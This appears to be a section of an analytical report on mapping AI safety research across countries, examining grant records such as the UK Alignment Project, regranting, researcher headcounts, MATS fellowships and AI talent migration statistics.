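Because records are scattered like this, even people in the field struggle to see who has money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a planned public database, says outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or about to run out of money. A shared database would also help map research across countries, but only if it recorded where people do the work.

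### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has funders and recipients from several countries, which makes it a good test of what grant records can show. The institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million when the institute announced the first awards in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about $36 million, or three times *Transformer*'s estimate for Open Philanthropy in 2024, although the British awards may cover more than one year.

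The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders. Six are public bodies or research organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia. Four are American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The other six are charities and investment funds, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 (£27 million across 60 awards).

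More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that these projects are in eight countries, but doesn't give the number of awards or the amount for each country.

Announcements by the institute and by recipients are enough to locate ten of the awards:

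| Country | Awards located | Where the lead researchers work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 | LawZero in Montreal, University of Toronto (2), University of Alberta (2) |
| United States | 4 | Stanford (3), Yale with MIT (1) |
| Germany | 1 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen |

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, is the source for two of the Stanford awards. The table contains no British awards, although Britain almost certainly has some. Ten awards that happened to be publicised are a poor guide to the other 50. An analyst could get a full count by starting with the institute's list of awardees and looking up every institution.

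The eight countries are also a poor guide to where people want to do alignment research, since applicants in at least 34 other countries won nothing. The applications would make a much better map. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had to give their organisation's country, their collaborators' names and affiliations, up to five relevant publications, and a link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile. These details would solve many of the problems in matching authors to institutions. The institute could publish the number of applicants and collaborators by country without identifying anybody.

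Some of the geography reflects the funders' rules. The guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and Canada's money went to Canadians. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR's own research programme funded four projects in Canada at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. That comes to C$660,000, or C$1.32 million if all four continue. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the recipients are fellows, also names CIFAR's programme as the source of their money. A map should therefore show this funding as staying in Canada. BetaKit's 2025 article *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* could reasonably have led an analyst to record C$1 million going from Canada to Britain, because it described a Canadian contribution to a British programme.

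Using the programme's average instead of actual amounts would also overstate Canada's funding from those four awards. At the mean of £450,000 each, they would total £1.8 million, but they are worth about £90,000 each in their first year, or roughly £360,000 together.

OpenAI contributed much more, £5.6 million, or about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money didn't affect how the institute chose projects and only let it fund more of those that had already passed review. If some of OpenAI's money went to Stanford, it returned to the United States, but a simple map would show Britain paying for American research.

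The programme may not be repeated. In February 2026 the government expected a second round that summer, but the project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A map that used only 2026 awards would show a surge in international funding from Britain that might disappear the following year. Announced sums can also differ from final spending, because the institute normally pays recipients monthly as they meet their targets.

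### Money that passes through several organisations

*Regranting* is when a funder gives money to another organisation to distribute. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California, $12 million to regrant. FAR.AI's *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety* lists grants to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich. Open Philanthropy's record would place all $12 million in the United States, but some of it went to Switzerland. At the time, FAR.AI considered only people nominated by trusted experts, so researchers outside those experts' networks had little chance of appearing on this map.

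Regranting can also make an analyst count the same money twice. Suppose an American company gives $1 million to a British fund, which then awards $600,000 to Stanford and $400,000 to an institute in Tübingen:

| Country | All grants received | After subtracting grants passed on |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| United States | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Germany | $400,000 | $400,000 |
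| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Adding up every record doubles the total and ranks Britain first, although none of the money stays there. Subtracting what each organisation passes on correctly shows where the money is spent. CORDIS's net contribution uses the same idea, but few private funders publish enough data to do this.

When the intermediary is in the same country as the researchers it funds, grant records give the right national total but can put the money in the wrong city. Canada's federal record puts C$27 million in central Toronto. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of safety funding to 12 projects in 2025, and some of the researchers were in Montreal. A student who used the federal record to choose a city would be misled about where the researchers work.

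*Fiscal sponsorship* causes similar errors. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that accepts money on behalf of a project that has no charitable status. Suppose Tomasz Nowak, the invented independent researcher in Kraków, wins $60,000 from an American fund for a year's work. If a charity in Berkeley receives the money for him, the record shows one American organisation paying another, and Poland does not appear. If the fund pays him directly, the record may not list a country.

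The Alignment Project's guidance mentions independent researchers as possible recipients, but applicants have to confirm that they represent an academic institution, a non-profit or a company. Someone like Nowak would probably have to apply through a host organisation, and the form asks for the host's country.

Analysts can fix some of these cases by searching for the project's name and checking where its staff live. They should keep a separate category for money whose final location they can't find. Assigning it to the intermediary's country would mostly inflate the total for the United States, where many of the field's charities and fiscal sponsors are based.

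### Spending that never becomes a grant

Research support can include computing as well as money. According to CIFAR, AWS offered the Alignment Project's recipients up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Credits can matter more than cash to a university group that wants to train or test large models, but their value is hard to compare with a salary. AWS presumably values them at the price it charges customers, which is more than it spends to provide the computing. The computers may also be in a different country from the researchers.

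Two awards with the same headline value could support very different amounts of work. One might pay for three researchers, and the other for one researcher and a lot of computing. An analyst who wants to know where expertise is growing should count cash and computing credits separately. The Alignment Project also offers recipients access to private investors, whose money would normally appear in company accounts and not in a list of grants.

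The largest omission from grant records is probably research that organisations pay for from their own budgets. OpenAI's announcement of its £5.6 million grant also describes substantial alignment work inside the company, but doesn't give the cost of that work. A map of grants would show OpenAI as a donor to a British programme and omit the safety researchers it employs in San Francisco. It would also omit those at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind in London.

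Grant records also miss the research that governments do in-house. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, whose salaries aren't grants. A map of awards could therefore show British money going from the institute to Stanford and Tübingen but leave out the institute's own team, one of the largest public teams in the field. Subtracting regrants and tracing fiscal sponsors wouldn't fix this, because grant records don't include the spending.

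Grant records are most useful for studying universities and small charities, which depend on outside money. They are much less useful for comparing countries. A country with big AI companies may need fewer grants to support the same number of safety researchers, so a low grant total doesn't necessarily mean that little research happens there.

### Joining grants to papers

Authors normally thank their funders near the end of a paper. An analyst can use these *funding acknowledgements* to link a grant to the research it paid for. The analyst extracts the funder's name and any award number, finds the matching grant record, and adds the paper's authors and affiliations to it.

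Searching acknowledgements for a grant works best when the funder requires specific wording. CISPA gives ELSA's grant agreement number as 101070617, so a search for that number should find the consortium's papers, including those by British and Swiss participants for whom CORDIS lists no amount. Papers from such consortia may also give grant numbers from UKRI and the Swiss government, which the analyst can use to trace the funding missing from CORDIS.

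Private grants are harder to match to papers because many have no public number. An author may thank Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, or the Long-Term Future Fund, which no longer exists. If Open Philanthropy made five grants to her university, its name won't show which one paid for the paper. If FAR.AI regranted Open Philanthropy's money to her, she may thank either or both. Papers funded by the EU are therefore easier to find than papers funded by foundations, and a count based on acknowledgements would probably exaggerate the EU's importance.

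Databases also miss many of the funding acknowledgements that authors make. Web of Science extracts them from the papers it covers, and publishers can deposit funding details with Crossref, but arXiv's standard preprint record has no field for funders. For much of the AI safety literature, someone has to read the papers to find the funders, or have a language model do it, as COMET did for affiliations.

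A correct match still doesn't show how much a grant contributed. Authors often thank three or four funders without explaining what each one paid for. They may thank a foundation for a travel grant in the same sentence as the government that paid their salaries for three years. Dividing credit for a paper equally among its funders is even more arbitrary than dividing it equally among its authors.

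Acknowledgements can also make money appear to go where it didn't. Kavita, for example, had a US foundation grant in 2022 and a paper with a Tsinghua author in 2023. If she thanks the foundation in that paper, matching the paper to the grant links an American funder to a Chinese address. The foundation may have paid only for Kavita's time, and may not have known about her co-author. A security official would be wrong to treat the match as evidence that American money went to Tsinghua. The analyst should look for wording that ties the grant to a particular author, such as her initials, and otherwise keep the recipient country listed in the grant record.

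## Staff lists, fellowships and career profiles: people whom papers miss

Many safety researchers at companies and government institutes have no grant and seldom publish. To include them, an analyst can list the organisations that do safety research, estimate how many people at each work on it, and add up the numbers. Unlike a count of papers, this headcount doesn't rise when AI tools help the same people write more.

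The best-known headcount put the field at about 400 people in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same author's 2025 estimates of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work. These figures are *full-time equivalents*, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

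### How the headcount works

For the 2025 edition, the author used web searches and Google's Gemini to look for organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list has 70 entries, from Anthropic to single professors' research groups, and the non-technical list has 45.

The author gives no totals by country. Here is a rough breakdown of the technical organisations still active in 2025, sorted by the location of their main office:

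| Country | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 340 | 55% |
| United Kingdom | about 140 | 23% |
| Canada | 10 | 2% |
| China | 10 | 2% |
| Czechia | 10 | 2% |
| Switzerland | 3 | under 1% |
| Spread over several countries, or unclear | about 110 | 17% |

Sorting by main office counts all of Google DeepMind's safety staff as British, including any in California. The undercount of China is a much bigger problem. All ten people counted there belong to one group at Peking University, while Concordia AI's 2026 report lists 28 key groups in China. If the other 27 had ten people each, China would have 280 and rank second. The non-technical list covers China better, with four organisations and 35 of the 489 people.

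Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical researchers, while the list shows ten. The list shows 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with ten people in one row and 40 in the other.

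Omissions probably matter more than these mistakes. A search for safety organisations is unlikely to find a professor who works on safety but doesn't use the label, at a university with no safety centre. The headcount's author accepted this in the forum exchange. He or she suspected that safety research at universities had grown faster than the new organisations, and that the true number could be much higher.

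The rise from 300 to 600 technical researchers is a poor measure of growth because the two figures come from different lists. On the 2025 list, the organisations that existed in 2022 have about 400 people, so the increase since then is closer to 50%. Even that figure is doubtful, because the list has one staff number per organisation, and the author's graph of past years seems to apply that number to every year since the organisation was founded. Anthropic, for example, would have had 40 safety researchers in the year it opened. The graph therefore shows growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones.

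Company figures are especially uncertain because outsiders have to guess how many employees work on safety. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is smaller than the headcount's total but of a similar order of magnitude, and it also rests on a rough estimate of how companies divide their staff.

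### Six hundred researchers and 56,000 papers

ETO's corpus implies about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 9,300 a year. If the 600 people in the headcount had written them all, each would have had to write about 16 a year alone. Most of the authors must therefore be people the headcount leaves out.

The two figures are compatible because they are based on different definitions of safety and different ways of counting people. ETO includes research on bias, explainability and attacks on image classifiers, much of which comes from ordinary computer science departments. Many of the authors it counts work on safety only occasionally. In Roytburg and Miller's conference corpus, 78% of safety and ethics authors had a single paper.

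A rough calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. At the Scopus collection's average of 3.55 authors per paper, 9,300 papers have about 33,000 author credits. If each author averages 1.5 safety papers a year and spends a tenth of their working time on them, those credits represent about 22,000 people but only 2,200 full-time equivalents. If a third of the work met the headcount's narrower definition of safety, about 700 full-time equivalents would remain.

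The last three assumptions are invented, so the close match with 600 proves nothing. Even if the totals matched, they could cover different people, since most safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences come from outside the recognised safety organisations. Despite its gaps, the headcount is more useful to a foundation that wants to know how many specialists already exist, while the papers are a better starting point for one that hopes to recruit people from neighbouring fields.

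### Fellowships that bring people to Berkeley and London

Headcounts also tend to miss people on short fellowships. The largest programme with published figures is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 as it moved to three a year. Three cohorts of that size would bring in 360 fellows a year, whose work would amount to about 75 full-time equivalents. The 2025 headcount lists MATS at 20 full-time equivalents.

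MATS moves people between countries as well as training them. For its autumn 2026 fellowship in Berkeley and London, it offered housing, meals, a stipend of $5,000 a month and, for fellows going to Berkeley, help with immigration (MATS, 2026). The winter 2027 cohort will also be mainly in those two cities. Few of the records discussed so far would show such a visit. A doctoral student from Delhi who spends ten weeks in Berkeley keeps her university affiliation, and she may not publish anything until she is home.

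Some visits lead to permanent moves, but there seem to be no public figures on how many. MATS reports what kind of work its former fellows do, but apparently not which countries they came from or where they live now. In its call for summer 2026, it said it had had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security. That 80% would include both an alumnus who went home to Bangalore and one who settled in San Francisco.

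Alumni surveys can be misleading too. MATS's 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and according to one analysis, the people who chose to answer were mostly engaged or successful. Suppose a programme has 400 alumni, 123 reply, and 80% of those who reply work on safety. If only half of the others do, the true share is 59%.

Older results show that the first months after a fellowship can be unsettled. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of one group were working full time on safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking a doctorate, 17% had not found a job, and 6% were at technical safety organisations. These percentages would fit a group of 18, in which 6% is one person. In the larger survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers often have no affiliation for a database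 to match, so a map could miss many former fellows just as they start their careers in safety.

### Where should a fellow's paper go?

Fellows' papers can be hard to place even when everyone gives a correct affiliation. Suppose three of our invented researchers write a paper during a MATS fellowship. Luc, a doctoral student in Montreal, spends the summer in Berkeley and lists his university. Tomasz Nowak from Kraków spends the summer in London and lists MATS, which the database places in the United States. Their mentor is Emma Clarke of Google DeepMind in London, and this time the database correctly places her in Britain.

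| Country | Where they did the work | Where they normally live | What the database shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| United Kingdom | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Canada | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Poland | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The American share is correct only because two errors cancel out. Luc's work in Berkeley is counted under Canada, and Nowak's work in London is counted under the United States. The choice between the first two columns depends on the map's purpose. A city that wants to know whether its fellowship office produces research needs the first, while a foundation looking for promising people in Poland needs the second.

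Mentors cause a similar problem in comparisons between institutions. Clarke's paper counts towards Google DeepMind's output, although the fellowship paid for the other two authors and brought the team together. For this reason, the Columbia students who studied 200 papers planned to check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had links to fellowships.

That check is feasible because MATS and several similar programmes keep public lists of the papers they contributed to. An analyst could match those papers to the fellowship dates and mark the authors who were fellows at the time. The programmes could make this much easier by publishing how many fellows in each cohort came from each country and how many worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely.

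### Five careers traced by hand

Some researchers' moves are easier to follow through job histories than through papers. China Focus used public career records to trace five people who had worked at or been affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group on AI policy:

| Person | Path | Move between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI, Google DeepMind | None, if he went to the London office |
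| Helen Toner | GovAI, CSET, OpenAI's board | China to the United States |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, OpenAI, UK AI Security Institute | Britain to the United States and back, if she moved for each job |
| Brian Tse | GovAI affiliate, Concordia AI | Unclear, since an affiliate may live elsewhere |
| Fynn Heide | GovAI, Safe AI Forum | Britain to the United States, if he moved for the job |

Except in Toner's row, the third column is inferred from where the organisations are, because the essay lists employers without places or dates. Such inferences can be wrong. According to her CSET biography, Toner lived in Beijing while she was a research affiliate of GovAI, so a guess based on GovAI's Oxford address would have put her in the wrong country. Her seat on OpenAI's board also would not have required her to live in California.

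Even so, these career histories record details that other methods would miss. Comparing first degrees with current workplaces can't show that someone left Britain and returned. Papers would help little more, because a board member or chief technology officer may publish nothing in the role.

China Focus presents GovAI's former staff as part of a network that would keep US–China research cooperation alive if any single channel closed. The five careers show that people from one small group reached influential positions in Britain, the United States and China, but not how typical this is, because the essay picked people who illustrate the network. GovAI may have had dozens of other staff and fellows who left the field or stayed in Oxford. A shared former employer also doesn't prove that people still talk to each other, let alone that their contact would survive a political crisis.

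To estimate how often GovAI's people move, someone would have to look up everyone who was on its staff page in, say, 2019. Web archives often hold old copies of staff pages. The work might take a week for a group of a few dozen people.

### Has the flow of AI researchers to the United States dried up?

Commercial databases do the same for hundreds of thousands of people, but they cover AI in general, not AI safety. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses one from Zeki Data, a British company that identifies people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models and follows their careers through public sources. The Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

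The "moving to" figure in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is almost certainly arrivals minus departures, although the wording suggests a count of arrivals. The chart beside the claim shows net flows, as does the one that Zeki Data (2025) released with its own report. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) described the Zeki report as showing that the United States had reached the point where as many people left as came.

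The American net flow was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. These are 12-month rolling averages. The 2025 values for all countries are multiples of one-twelfth, so they are probably monthly averages of whole numbers of people. We can then convert them to yearly totals and work backwards from the two percentages:

| Year | Net arrivals per month | Net arrivals per year |
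|---|---|---|
| 2017, implied by the 89% fall | about 236 | about 2,800 |
| 2022, the peak | 324.6 | about 3,900 |
| 2024, implied by the 80% fall | about 130 | about 1,600 |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 |

A net flow can fall by 89% without anything like an 89% fall in arrivals. Here are two ways it could have happened, with invented numbers for arrivals and departures:

| | Arrivals | Departures | Net |
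|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 |
| 2025, if only arrivals changed | 2,512 | 2,200 | 312 |
| 2025, if only departures changed | 5,000 | 4,688 | 312 |

Arrivals halve in the first case and don't change in the second, so quite different policies might help. Easier visas could bring arrivals back up, but they would do less to stop people from leaving.

Slow profile updates may also exaggerate the 80% fall in 2025, and some of it could disappear when Zeki revises its data. People often take months to add a new job to an online profile, and until they do, Zeki leaves them in their last known country. It therefore probably undercounts both arrivals and departures in the newest year, which pulls the net figure towards zero. Zeki smooths its data with a 12-month average to reduce the effect, but the average can't include moves that nobody has reported yet. The decline between 2022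 and 2024 is more trustworthy because people have had longer to update their profiles.

### What happens to China in these data

Zeki's database doesn't cover people in China, but the AI Index uses it to say that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The database includes 220,520 people in the United States and 50,460 in India, which comes second, so it can only show that the United States is ahead of the other countries it covers. The Carnegie Endowment's study of NeurIPS authors found more of them working in China than in the United States.

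China also seems to be missing from the flows. In 2025, eight of the 21 countries in the Index's chart gained people, 502 in total, and 11 lost people, 498 in total. If the data included moves to and from the rest of the world, these totals would be unlikely to match so closely. Zeki's figures therefore probably cover little besides moves among the 21 countries. A researcher who leaves California for Beijing may not count as a departure, and one who goes the other way may not count as an arrival.

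The AI Index's other source on migration is LinkedIn, where people enter their own location and skills. A member counts as AI talent if she lists at least two AI engineering skills or has had an AI job, a much wider group than Zeki's. Stanford HAI ranks countries by net arrivals of such people in 2025 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members:

| Country | Net AI arrivals per 10,000 members |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 |
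| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 |
| Australia | 1.79 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.77 |
| Switzerland | 1.72 |
| Singapore | 1.36 |
| Canada | 1.23 |
| United States | 1.22 |
| United Kingdom | 1.04 |

Hong Kong, at 1.14, falls between the last two. The denominator is all LinkedIn members in the country, including those with no connection to AI, so small countries can easily come first. If Luxembourg had 400,000 members, its rate would mean about 210 extra people, while the American rate in a country with 200 million members would mean 24,400.

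The rates are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. A second chart in the same chapter gives 2025 rates of 0.92 for the United States, 7.76 for Luxembourg and 0.07 for Canada, and the appendix uses 1.07 as an example for the United States. The Index doesn't explain the differences, which may come from different time windows. Canada is level with the United States in one chart and close to zero in the other, while Zeki's data show Canada losing about 85 people a year.

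LinkedIn's list of countries includes Hong Kong but not mainland China. The American figure covers moves to any destination, but it can count people who leave for China only if they change their location on LinkedIn after they arrive. Someone who takes a job in Beijing has less reason to keep her profile up to date than someone who moves to London. LinkedIn's data therefore probably understate departures to China and make the American balance look better than it is.

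### A small inflow and a large stock

Carnegie's American "net gain" of 2,145 researchers is consistent with the collapse Zeki reports. Carnegie's figure is based on first degrees, so it reflects decades of past migration, while Zeki's is the balance for a single year. The yearly inflow can shrink to almost nothing long before the number of people who came earlier falls much.

Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers from abroad and 2% of them leave each year, about the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found among Chinese researchers at American institutions. Suppose also that 500 new ones normally arrive each year, but arrivals then fall by 90%, to 50.

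| Year | Foreign researchers if 500 arrive each year | Foreign researchers if 50 arrive each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,300 | 9,850 |
| 3 | 10,882 | 9,559 |
| 5 | 11,441 | 9,279 |

After five years of very low immigration, the country still has 93% of the foreign researchers it began with. A study like Zeki's would have shown a loss from the first year, when 200 people left and 50 came. A study like Carnegie's would still show a large net gain, so an official who read only that kind of study would learn of the change years late.

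This explains why both results can be true, but neither confirms the other. Carnegie's sample consists largely of people who trained in China, whose moves Zeki seems to leave out. If Chinese researchers stopped coming to the United States, Zeki's American figure might hardly change.

Neither source shows what is happening to safety researchers. Zeki has identified 658,000 people, so even if all 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount were among them, they would make up less than 0.1%. Their proportionate share of the 312 net arrivals would be less than one person. MATS may bring more safety researchers than that to Berkeley in a single summer, though most might leave in the autumn.
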